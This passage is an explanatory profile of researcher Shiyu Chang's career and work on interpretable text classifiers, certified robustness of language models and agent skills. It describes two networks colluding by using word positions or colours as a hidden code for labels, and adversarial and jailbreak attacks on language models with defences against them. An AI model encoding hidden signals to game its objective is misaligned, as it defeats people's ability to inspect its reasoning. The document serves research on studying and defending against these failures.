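# Shiyu Chang: career and research from Illinois to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and UC Santa Barbara

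## Education, posts and main co-authors

Shiyu Chang is a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) who works on machine learning for language and images. Much of his recent research concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. His earlier papers on text deal more often with classifiers, models that assign an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Some of his work is on adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. For example, replacing one word with a synonym might change a classifier's label for a review from positive to negative. He also studies unlearning, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material, such as a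 copyrighted novel.

Dated posts and papers are a better guide to when Chang did his research than official descriptions are. His homepage, UC Santa Barbara's *Shiyu Chang* page and Mecartea's notice *Join us in welcoming Shiyu Chang to the UCSB Computer Science Department* all carry nearly the same sentence, that he has lately been studying how to make predictions easier for people to interpret and how human intuition can make AI more robust. Mecartea wrote the notice for his arrival in 2021, so "lately" refers to about five years ago. The sentence mentions neither LLMs nor unlearning.

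### From Illinois to Santa Barbara

Chang earned his bachelor's degree and doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. His doctorate was in electrical and computer engineering, under Thomas S. Huang, and the university's record for Chang (2016), *Similarity learning in the era of big data*, dates the thesis to 4 November 2016. Two committee members are relevant to his later career: Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, a speech researcher at Illinois, and Charu Aggarwal, listed at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York on IEEE ICDM's *Awards* page for 2015. Aggarwal and Chang had published together as early as 2011, so Chang had a tie to IBM well before he finished the degree.

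His first post after Illinois was at that same research center. He then moved to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which the company runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's *Shiyu Chang* page gives the order of the two posts but no dates. Its list of his papers with the lab goes back to 2018, which suggests that he had moved by then.

Chang joined the UCSB faculty in the summer of 2021, at the same time as Lei Li, who had founded and directed an AI laboratory at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In UC Santa Barbara's *News Briefs* that autumn, the department chair, Tevfik Bultan, said both had left lucrative industry positions. Chang credited his late adviser. "A teacher changed my life," he said, and he wanted to do the same for his own students. He also wanted his research to address a limitation of deep learning, which did very well on benchmarks but had seen little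 use in settings such as medicine. He said this was because people and algorithms had no efficient way to communicate; people supplied data, and the network returned a single prediction that nobody could inspect.

UC Santa Barbara's faculty page lists Chang as an associate professor. His homepage still says "Assistant Professor", but the university is the better authority on its own appointments. He was promoted after 6 November 2024, when the university's news story about a grant he had won, *An NSF Early CAREER Award to Improve Large Language Models* (2024), still described him as an assistant professor. The MIT-IBM lab lists him as a current research scientist as well as an associate professor at UCSB. That listing is probably either outdated or a courtesy, since his homepage puts the lab post in the past and a paper from April 2026 gives UCSB as his only affiliation.

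At Santa Barbara he has taught the introductory machine learning course and, in the winters of 2022 and 2023, a graduate special-topics course on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people attack learned models and how to defend them. He was therefore already teaching robustness before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### A thesis about social networks

The doctoral work was about something else. Similarity learning is the problem of working out, from data and for a particular task, which things count as alike, instead of fixing a rule by hand. Chang studied it in social media, where the data are large, varied and fast-moving, and split the problem into four questions:

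1. People and items in a network have links to one another, and they also have content, such as text. How much should each of these count toward similarity?
2. Social media data are huge and full of noise. How can an algorithm learn similarity between pairs efficiently under those conditions?
3. The content comes in several forms, such as pictures and words. How can one compare across them, given the gap between raw data and what the data mean?
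4. Users' wants and the items on offer keep changing. How can a model represent that change and still produce decisions in time?

An invented example illustrates the first question. In a network of research papers, the citations are the links and the abstracts are the content. Papers A and B cite mostly the same works, but one uses the word "recommendation" and the other "collaborative filtering". Papers C and D both use the word "network" often, but C is about telephone lines, D is about neurons, and they share no citations. Comparing words groups C with D and separates A from B, while comparing citations does the reverse. If a reader marks A and B as alike and C and D as unlike, an algorithm can learn from those marks to give citations more weight in this network. A reader with a different purpose would mark the papers differently and get a different measure.

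In *Factorized Similarity Learning In Networks*, Chang, Qi and colleagues (2014) built a method that measures the similarity of nodes in a network by combining links, content and the user's judgments in one function. Earlier measures such as SimRank, which rates two nodes as similar when their neighbours are similar, rarely used anything but the links. The new method did better than existing ones on two collections of computer science publications, DBLP and CoRA, and has a parallel version for large data.

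The paper won a prize at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM), but sources differ on which one. CAHSI, a computing education alliance, credits him with a "best paper award" on its *Shiyu Chang* profile page. The conference's own list shows that the paper won the Best Student Paper Award and that the 2014 Best Paper Award went to Sam Maurus and Claudia Plant for *Ternary Matrix Factorization*. A Michigan State University news item about one of the co-authors, *Jiayu Zhou to use NSF CAREER Award to enable computers to perform*, also lists the student award.

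Other papers from these years match the remaining questions. One from 2015 dealt with networks with different kinds of nodes, and two from 2016 and 2017 dealt with networks and recommender systems whose data arrive as a stream. The thesis's keywords include link prediction, recommendation, and search and retrieval, but none concerns explaining a model's output or defending a model against attack. Any turn toward trustworthy language technology therefore began after 2016.

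### The people in the author lists

Chang rarely publishes alone, and a few co-authors appear on most of his papers. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 80 of his publications from 2011 to 2026 on its *Chang, Shiyu* page. The counts below come from that list.

Yang Zhang co-wrote 28 of them, more than anyone else. Zhang also earned a doctorate at Illinois, under Hasegawa-Johnson, and then took almost the same route as Chang, working at IBM Research in Yorktown before joining the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, according to the lab's *Yang Zhang* page. Zhang brought speech research to the collaboration. With Kaizhi Qian and others, the two worked on AutoVC (2019), which converts one speaker's voice into another's, and ContentVec (2022), which represents what a person says while removing information about who is speaking. Zhang's listed interests now include the reliability and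 interpretability of LLMs, so the two have moved in the same direction.

Zhangyang Wang comes next, with 26 papers. Nine date from 2014 to 2017, all co-written with Huang, and most of those concern blurred, compressed or very small images. The later papers are mostly about making neural networks smaller. Several of them concern the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a big network contains a much smaller one that could do as well if trained by itself.

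Sijia Liu, who has 23 joint papers with Chang, specializes in optimization and robustness. Their first, in 2018, was on zeroth-order optimization, which means finding the best setting of a system from its outputs alone, without the gradients that normally guide training. Someone attacking or defending a model they can query but not inspect works under the same constraint, and in 2022 Liu, Chang and others used the same mathematics to make such models more robust. Liu is now at Michigan State University and keeps an affiliation with the MIT-IBM lab. Schmidt Sciences' *Sijia Liu* page lists unlearning first among examples of Liu's current research. Wang is also a co-author on 13 of the 23 papers, and much of this work came from one team, often with Tianlong Chen as first author.

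Mo Yu (10 papers) works on language and first wrote with Chang in 2017, when Chang was at IBM. In 2018 they published on question answering, where a system finds the right passages in a large collection and then chooses among candidate answers. Tommi Jaakkola (8) and Regina Barzilay (3) are professors at MIT, and according to Chang's homepage, he worked closely with both while at the lab. Barzilay's papers with him are about text classifiers that learn from very few examples or stay accurate when the setting changes. Jaakkola contributed more of the theory, including a 2019 paper on guarantees for classifiers that average over randomly altered inputs. Chang, Zhang, Yu and Jaakkola together wrote the main papers on classifiers that show which words they used.

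All of these numbers are minimums, and they underrepresent Chang's language research and work with Yu and Barzilay. ML Anthology does not cover ACL, EMNLP or NAACL, the main conferences on language processing, or the data mining conferences where Chang published his thesis work. A broader index, dblp, listed 125 conference papers and 14 journal articles on its *Shiyu Chang* page by spring 2025. The papers missing from ML Anthology include one on defending LLMs at NAACL 2024 and one on unlearning at EMNLP 2024.

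### From first author to last

In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, and the last is usually the senior person who runs the group. Chang is first author on four of the 80 papers, the latest in 2020. He shares first authorship on three of the four. On his homepage he marks Zhang and Wei Han as equal contributors to a 2017 paper on recurrent neural networks, and Zhang and Yu as equal contributors to two papers on rationales, the words a classifier selects and bases its prediction on.

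He is last author on 15 of these papers, all from 2022 or later. The homepage also marks his students and interns, who lead most of the 15: Bairu Hou and Qiucheng Wu, who started with him in 2021, Yujian Liu and Jiabao Ji, who started in 2022, and Guanhua Zhang, who left in 2023 for a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The subject of a recent paper may therefore reflect a student's interests as much as Chang's. He also still publishes with earlier collaborators. Yang Zhang is a co-author on 11 of the 15, and Jaakkola was still a co-author in 2026.

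### Recent work on cost and agents

Much of the group's work published in 2025 and 2026 is about making LLMs cheaper or more capable, not safer. ThinkPrune, a preprint in April 2025 and a journal article in 2026, uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to shorten the long chain of reasoning that some models write before they answer. Each word of that chain takes time and money to generate. KVLink, from February 2025, reduces the cost of processing the input. When an LLM reads a document, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, but it normally has to recalculate them if the same document appears again after different text. KVLink lets the model reuse the stored results. Yujia Bao, who had been first author on the papers with Barzilay, is one of its co-authors.

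The group has also moved into agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with software tools. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are files of instructions, code and advice that an agent can load when a task calls for them. Chang, Zhang and Jaakkola are jointly credited as advisers. Skills had become popular on the main agent platforms, and tests on an existing benchmark, SkillsBench, had shown that they help. But people had written the benchmark's skills specifically for the test tasks, in some cases including the web address of the data, and the agent was given them without having to search.

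The study removed those advantages one at a time. It collected 34,198 real skills from public code repositories, ran three models current in early 2026 three times on each of 84 SkillsBench tasks, and measured the percentage of runs that passed.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
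| Tailored skills, agent decides what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches a pool that includes the tailored skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a pool without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

In the fourth row, nearly all the benefit is gone. Claude scores three points higher than it does with no skills, while the other two models score slightly lower than with none. Liu and colleagues attribute those lower scores to agents wasting effort on irrelevant instructions. That is plausible, but the differences are tiny. Each figure is based on 252 runs, so Qwen's shortfall of 0.8 points is about two runs. The decline is also uneven. When the researchers added irrelevant skills alongside the tailored ones, Claude dropped from 51.2% to 43.5%, but Qwen rose from 31.6% to 33.7%. The large drop from the top of the table to the bottom is much harder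 to attribute to chance.

Part of the problem was choosing which skills to load. Claude loaded all the tailored skills in only 49% of runs when no others were available, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were included. Kimi loaded skills more often, but this didn't improve its results.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues then had the agent attempt the task, judge which of the skills it had found were useful, and rewrite them into a new set for that task. With the tailored skills in the pool, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2%, although Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work with no tailored skills, searching and rewriting together raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 65.5%. On SkillsBench without the tailored skills, rewriting did not help Claude, which scored 38.4% before and 37.9% after. An LLM judge had rated the skills that agents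 found there as less relevant than in the other settings, and the researchers concluded that rewriting amplifies useful material but cannot make up for its absence.

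## Training a text classifier to show which words it used

A beer review may cover the drink's look, smell and taste, and a classifier can label the review positive without showing which sentence mattered. From 2019 to 2021, Chang, Yang Zhang, Mo Yu and Tommi Jaakkola wrote four papers on classifiers that show which words they used. Each paper addresses a different way the same basic design goes wrong.

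*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced that design, now known as selective rationalization. One neural network, the selector, reads the whole text and marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A second, the predictor, receives only the kept words, called the rationale, and outputs a label. The training data contain texts and labels but no example rationales. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the predictor's errors, and penalties keep the selection short and in consecutive stretches. Dropped words cannot have affected the predictor, which never receives them, and most other ways of explaining a neural network don't offer this guarantee.

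### Collusion between the two networks

The guarantee doesn't show why the selector kept a word. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the selector can already tell from the full text whether a review is positive. It could then keep only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor could learn to infer the label from the word's position and get every label right, but the one-word rationale wouldn't explain what made the review positive or negative.

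Similarly, when they trained the 2016 design on comments about beer's appearance, with a tight limit on length, the selector tended to keep colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review. Most of these comments begin with the colour, so the two networks could use some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". The code did not work as well on new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read all the text.

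Their first remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the dropped words. Training penalizes the selector unless the complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. A selector that keeps one coded word leaves all the real evidence among the dropped words, so the complement predictor does well and the selector is penalized.

The second remedy is a selector that first classifies the full text and then picks words to support that label. This improves accuracy but also makes collusion easier, since the selector already has a label to encode in its choice of words. The results on beer appearance, with about 10% of words kept, show both effects. Precision here is the percentage of kept words that human annotators also marked as about appearance.

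| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.05 | 86.14 |
| With complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 |
| With label-first selector | 87.10 | 68.37 |
| With both | 86.16 | 85.67 |

A classifier given the full text reached 87.59% accuracy. The label-first selector nearly matched that on its own, but its precision was almost 18 points below the 2016 design's. Among the models that select rationales, it had the highest accuracy and the worst rationales.

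In a harder test, two people saw only the dropped words and guessed whether the review was positive. They were right 63.5% of the time with the 2016 design and 58.0% with the full new model. Chance is 50%, so the words the new model dropped still contained some evidence.

### Evidence for and against each label

Many reviews contain both praise and complaints, and a single selection of words mixes them. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), Chang, Zhang and colleagues trained a selector for each label, so that a user can see the best evidence for "positive" and the best evidence for "negative" in the same text.

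The selector for "positive" trains on both positive and negative reviews. In a positive review it picks real evidence, and in a negative one it picks whatever words would make the review look positive. Another network, the discriminator, receives only the picked words and predicts which kind of review they came from.

This setup should make collusion pointless. Suppose "excellent" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, while nearly all reviews contain a comma. If the selector picks commas in positive reviews, it can pick just as many in negative ones, and the discriminator cannot tell the two selections apart. It cannot do this with "excellent", because 95% of negative reviews don't contain the word. The selector therefore does best by picking words that are much more common under one label. Chang and his co-authors proved this only for a simplified case in which words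 occur independently and their order doesn't matter.

Chang and colleagues compared rationales with human annotations using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with recall, the share of the human-marked words that the model kept. On Amazon book reviews, the new method scored 43.6 and the 2016 design scored 29.5. The new method also did best on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. The exception was beer aroma, where it scored 40.1 and the 2016 design scored 57.3. They suggest that passages about aroma often mix praise with complaint, so a method that picks one side misses much of what the annotators marked. That is plausible, though it also means the benchmark did not quite fit the task.

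The evidence against a label was sometimes about a different aspect from the one being rated. For a positive label on a beer's appearance, the opposing evidence was "really light body like water", which was about how the beer felt in the mouth. In the hotel reviews, the opposing evidence on cleanliness led people to guess the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, but the words were often about another aspect of the hotel.

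### Words that work in every data source

Punctuation is an obviously bad explanation, but meaningful words can also mislead. Beers that smell good usually taste good, so words about smell help to predict the taste score, and a selector trained only for accuracy may choose them. In *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), Chang, Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude such words by using data from several sources, such as reviews of different brands. They assumed that real evidence is linked to the label in the same way in every source, while coincidental links vary in strength.

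Suppose the label is whether a reviewer liked the taste, and the reviews come in equal numbers from two sources. Words about taste predict the label correctly 80% of the time in both sources. Words about smell do so 90% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. Both kinds of words are 80% accurate across all the reviews, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either kind.

The method uses two predictors that receive the selected words, but only one also receives the source. Each predictor's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, measured in nats. When evidence is right a fraction *p* of the time, the lowest possible average loss is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.500 for 80%, 0.325 for 90% and 0.611 for 70%. For smell words, the predictor that receives the source has an average loss of (0.325 + 0.611) / 2 = 0.468.

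| Selected words | Loss without source | Loss with source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Smell | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 |

The selector minimizes the loss without the source plus the gap multiplied by λ, a weight that the researchers choose. Taste words give a total of 0.500 and smell words give 0.500 + 0.032λ, so the selector picks taste words for any positive λ. The size of λ matters more when the misleading words are slightly better predictors. If smell words were right 92% and 72% of the time, their loss without the source would be 0.471, and the selector would pick taste words only if λ exceeded about 0.82.

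The film-review experiment used the same percentages. Chang and colleagues split 25,000 IMDB reviews into two halves and inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of sentences. The choice of mark matched the label 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. In the test reviews it matched only 10% or 30% of the time, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The 2016 design kept the inserted mark in 78.24% of test reviews and was 72.25% accurate. The new method never kept it and was 87.05% accurate.

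The result is clear, but the test favoured the method because the two halves differed in exactly the way it detects. The researchers also tuned the settings, including λ, on reviews in which the mark had no link to the label, and people with real data may not have such a set.

The beer test was more natural. The researchers trained on 10,000 reviews in which scores for different aspects went closely together, and formed the two sources according to how closely. With 20 words kept, F1 scores were:

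| Aspect | 2016 design | With complement predictor | Invariant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

For appearance, the complement-predictor model classified the validation set more accurately, at 82.6% against 81.3%, although its rationales were mostly about the wrong thing. These F1 scores are not comparable with those in the 2019 papers, because the 2020 training data were deliberately misleading.

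### A trap in the training

The four researchers reported in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) that the basic design could also get stuck, a problem they called interlocking. They imagine a review with two sentences, the first more informative. Early in training the selector happens to keep the second, so the predictor learns only from second sentences. If the selector then switches to the first, the predictor does badly because it hasn't been trained on first sentences, and training pushes the selector back. In their numerical example, the loss is 2 when both networks rely on the second sentence and 1 when both rely on the first, but 10 if only the selector switches and 20 if only the predictor does.

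The cause is the shape of the loss. If the selector keeps the first sentence with probability *p*, the average loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line in *p*. Retraining the predictor for every *p* selects the lowest of these lines at each point, which gives a concave curve (it bulges upward). Its low points are at the ends, where the selector always keeps the same sentence, and training that starts near the wrong end can converge to it.

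Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that takes in the whole text, weighting each part by the selector's probability of keeping it. This predictor normally gives some weight to both sentences, so it can detect that the first is better. The selector is trained through this predictor, while a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, only the predictor that uses the kept words remains, which preserves the original guarantee.

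To create the trap deliberately, the researchers first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then set the task to aroma or palate. After 20 rounds of this training on aroma, the 2016 design kept the opening sentence in 80.5% of test reviews and had an F1 of 11.0, while A2R kept it in 41.5% and had an F1 of 46.3. After 20 rounds on palate, both methods failed, with an F1 of 0.6 each, although A2R still predicted 76.7% of labels correctly. A version that learned only from weighted text also failed, even though in theory it should not interlock. The researchers therefore suspected a different fault, that the predictor had become too fixed to learn.

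The gains were smaller without a deliberate trap. F1 rose from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma, and barely changed on appearance. On film reviews, F1 rose from 24.1 to 34.9.

Other researchers considered the problem unsolved. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, say that earlier remedies only reduce interlocking. They train the two networks separately, using a genetic search.

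### Whether a rationale shows how the model decided

A more basic objection is that the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads every word, and it is a neural network that nobody can inspect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier on the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words. It could predict the 2016 design's decisions on film reviews 69.1% of the time, where chance was 50%. They accept that this does not prove the predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the design rules it out. They would instead predict from the full text first, then select words as evidence for that decision, and check that those words lead to the same label.

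In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), Zheng, Booth and colleagues describe a selector that predicts the label itself, then keeps the three most positive or negative words to match. The rationale would look sensible but would not show how the selector had chosen the label. They argue that the label-first selector of 2019 does not fix this, because it can keep all the relevant words, leaving none for the complement predictor, and add a small cue that is the only thing the main predictor uses.

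They also replaced single words in film-review sentences with words of similar meaning. People judged that 91 of 100 such changes left the sentiment the same. Even when the model's prediction also stayed the same, the selected words changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. Graduate students who tried to match selections to sentences got 45 of 80 right, close to what guessing would produce.

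Neither group tested the models that Chang and his co-authors built, so these numbers don't show how much the remedies help, but the argument about a hidden decision still applies to those models. In a few lines of the conclusion to their 2021 interlocking paper, Chang and his co-authors reply that learning through weighted text makes the selector more interpretable and might lead to fully interpretable models. No experiment in the paper tests this, and the weights come from the same opaque selector, so the objection stands. A rationale can show which words were enough for the predictor, which is useful for catching a classifier that relies on punctuation, but it can't show why the selector chose them.

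### Later tests and large language models

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), a more recent study of the design, Liu, Niu and colleagues found that a selector can create false links between words and labels even in clean data. They trained a predictor on random fragments, each a tenth of a beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training set. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments held little real evidence. The first predictor may have memorized its training set, since it did much worse on new reviews.

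Liu and colleagues' remedy is better evidence that false links matter. They trained an attacker to find selections that flip the predictor's answer, and trained the predictor to treat those selections as uninformative. On hotel service, this raised the 2016 design's F1 from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. They report rationales comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from 2024.

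The problem persists with stronger networks. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) tested the 2016 design with BERT, an early pretrained language model. On beer aroma, BERT was 82% accurate, compared with 78% for an older kind of network, but it consistently kept meaningless tokens in the examples shown. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe the training as a "chicken and egg" problem, because each network can learn well only if the other is already good. They have a small model learn from a larger one's rationales and predictions, which improved the small model's accuracy on film reviews and images.

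Direct uses with LLMs are harder to find. Liu and colleagues propose that a small rationale model could clean the texts used to fine-tune an LLM, but they did not test it. More often, researchers ask an LLM to explain its own answer. Unlike in the two-network design, nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the explanation, so researchers have to test for faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that training raised the correlation between the influences a model predicted and the actual ones from near zero to over 0.66. The model still did not mention those influences when it explained itself.

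*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to change their own decision. Larger models did this more faithfully. Using rationales in the prompt to guide the edits brought the edits closer to the evidence people would choose, but made them less faithful to what the model had used.

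## Defending language models against altered inputs

A classifier that relies on punctuation is also easy to fool, because adding a comma can change its prediction. Chang's second line of research concerns defences against such changes, which are called adversarial perturbations. A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness is stronger than such testing because it guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the model's prediction on a given input. One way to get this guarantee for a large neural network is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. Chang worked on randomized smoothing for images and molecules in 2019, and for LLMs in 2023 and 2024.

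### From pixels to symbols

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for the technique in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They added random noise to every pixel of an image. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and the altered image look much the same, so the votes can't differ by much. Their guarantee covers changes up to a certain total distance, which suits pixels because their brightness can change by small amounts. For text, it makes more sense to count how many words have changed, since a word can't be changed slightly in the same way.

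*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan, Chang and Jaakkola, 2019) extended the guarantee to changes of this kind. The method keeps the value at each position in the input with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. It then calculates the worst case among all classifiers with the same share of correct votes on the original input.

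Suppose the input is a string of 0s and 1s, the classifier votes on random copies in which each position keeps its value 80% of the time, and the attacker flips one position of the input. Copies with the original value at that position make up 80% of all copies before the attack and 20% after it. In the worst case, the classifier is right on all of these copies, which become rare after the attack. If it is right on 90% of copies before the attack, it must also be right on half of the remaining 20%. After the attack it is right on 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%, so the majority answer stays correct. This is guaranteed whenever the classifier is right on more than 87.5% of copies before the attack. The guarantee is "tight" because nobody could prove a larger one without knowing more about the classifier.

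On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method guaranteed 53.8% accuracy against any change to one value, compared with 37.2% for the earlier noise. With seven altered values, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%. These changes are tiny, because each image has 150,528 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The guarantee can understate a classifier's robustness. On small images of handwritten digits, an exhaustive search showed that the classifier was right on 92.6% of images under every possible change to two pixels, but the guarantee covered only 77.4%.

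Lee and colleagues did not test the method on text. In a footnote, they explain that it also works for fixed-length sequences of tokens, and give a hand of playing cards as an example.

Chang also worked on other approaches with Sijia Liu. A 2022 paper improved fast adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. TextGrad (2023) uses gradients to find altered texts that expose a language model's weaknesses. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which companies often don't provide for their LLMs, whereas smoothing needs only the model's answers.

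### How hiding words gives a guarantee

The LLM work builds on a simpler kind of noise, which Levine and Feizi (2019) used in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They hid most of the pixels in each copy of an image instead of replacing them with random values, because a classifier can identify missing pixels but can't distinguish random values from real ones. On ImageNet, their guarantee covered 16 altered pixels for the median image, compared with one altered value for the method of Lee and colleagues.

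The same argument works for words. Take a text of *L* words, show *k* of them in each copy and mask the rest, and let an attacker alter *d* words. There are C(*L*, *k*) ways to choose the visible words, and C(*L* − *d*, *k*) of them avoid every altered word. The probability that a copy shows at least one altered word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(*L* − *d*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*).

A copy that hides all the altered words is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text, so the model's vote is the same for both. Only the votes on the other copies can change, so no label's share can move by more than Δ. If the winning label has a share above one half plus Δ, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker writes.

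For a text of 20 words, the winning share must exceed these values:

| Altered words | 2 words visible | 5 words visible | 10 words visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 75.0% | No guarantee possible |
| 2 | 69.5% | 94.7% | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 78.4% | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 94.7% | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |

If half the words in each copy are masked, a single altered word remains visible in half the copies, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough to guarantee the result. A useful guarantee requires masking most of the words, but a model given only two words in 20 will often get the answer wrong.

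Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, measured how masking affects accuracy with RoBERTa, a language model that they trained on masked text. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, accuracy was 92.4% with 30% of words masked, 81.4% with 80%, and 49.6%, about chance, with 90%. On AG News, where the task is to sort news items into four topics, accuracy was still 91.1% with 90% of words masked. Many words in a news item indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one. For more than half of the texts, the method certified that changing any two words on SST-2, or any five on AG News, would not change the prediction.

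Those certificates use a less demanding condition than the one above. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the proportion of copies showing an altered word that voted for the right label before the alteration, because only those votes can be lost. This is correct in principle, but β depends on which words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues estimate β with the overall vote share, which can be too low.

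For example, suppose that 58% of the copies of a 20-word review receive a "positive" vote when two words are visible. The word "love" is visible in 10% of the copies, and all of these receive a "positive" vote. An attacker who replaces the word could change all of those votes, leaving 48%, which is no longer a majority. The estimate predicts a loss of only 5.8 points, leaving 52.2%, so it would certify the prediction even though changing one word can reverse it.

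### Having the model repair its own input

Training an LLM to read masked text is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it if the model is closed. Earlier researchers had trained a separate network to clean up the noisy copies. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead had the LLM fill in the masked words, guided by a few examples in the prompt, and then classify the completed text. The guarantee still holds because the words are filled in after masking, so identical masked copies are still treated the same way. When at least 70% of the words are masked, the method deletes the masks instead, since the model would be guessing most of the sentence. Chang was the last author, and Liu was a co-author.

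Ji, Hou and colleagues published the work at NAACL in 2024 as *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, adding tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an LLM give answers it was trained to refuse. Both papers report the same classification results for Alpaca, an LLM from 2023. The attack in this table, DeepWordBug, slightly changes the spelling of words.

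| Defence | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 under attack | AG News accuracy | AG News under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 58.5 |
| Synonym replacement | 85.0 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 55.5 |
| Random masking | 84.0 | 52.5 | 82.0 | 58.0 |
| Self-denoising | 90.0 | 64.5 | 84.0 | 70.0 |

Both papers report gains of 13.2% and 19.7% over the next-best method, but these are relative figures, equal to 7.5 and 11.5 percentage points. The 1.2% loss of ordinary accuracy on AG News is also relative, and equals one percentage point. Under a second attack, TextBugger, self-denoising led by 13 points on AG News but only 1.5 on SST-2, or three of the 200 test texts.

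These results were measured in tests and carry no guarantee. The researchers masked only 5% of words, or one word in a 20-word sentence, so an altered word would appear in 95% of copies. There is also some doubt about how hard the attack was, because Zeng and colleagues had found that majority voting can mislead attacks guided by the model's scores, a group in which they included DeepWordBug. This doubt matters less for the comparison with random masking, which also uses a vote.

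The certified results come from much heavier masking. With up to 5% of words altered, self-denoising beat random masking by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These must also be relative figures, since accuracy on 100 test texts could change only in whole percentage points. Zhang and colleagues follow Zeng and colleagues' certification procedure, which uses an estimate of β, so the certificates are not strict guarantees.

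The repair step may have contributed little to them. On SST-2, the best masking rate was 20% or 30% for certificates covering up to 4% of words, and at least 70% for larger ones. On AG News, the best rate rose from 50% to 70% when the certificate grew from 2% to 3% of words. The percentages reported by Zeng and colleagues suggest that texts are typically about 19 words long in SST-2 and 38 in AG News. A certificate for 4% of a 19-word text, or 2% of a 38-word one, doesn't cover even one changed word. Once certificates covered at least one word, the best rate was nearly always one at which the method deletes the masks and the LLM repairs nothing. Alpaca had not been trained to read text full of mask symbols, so the advantage over random masking probably came from removing them.

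### Measured results against jailbreaks

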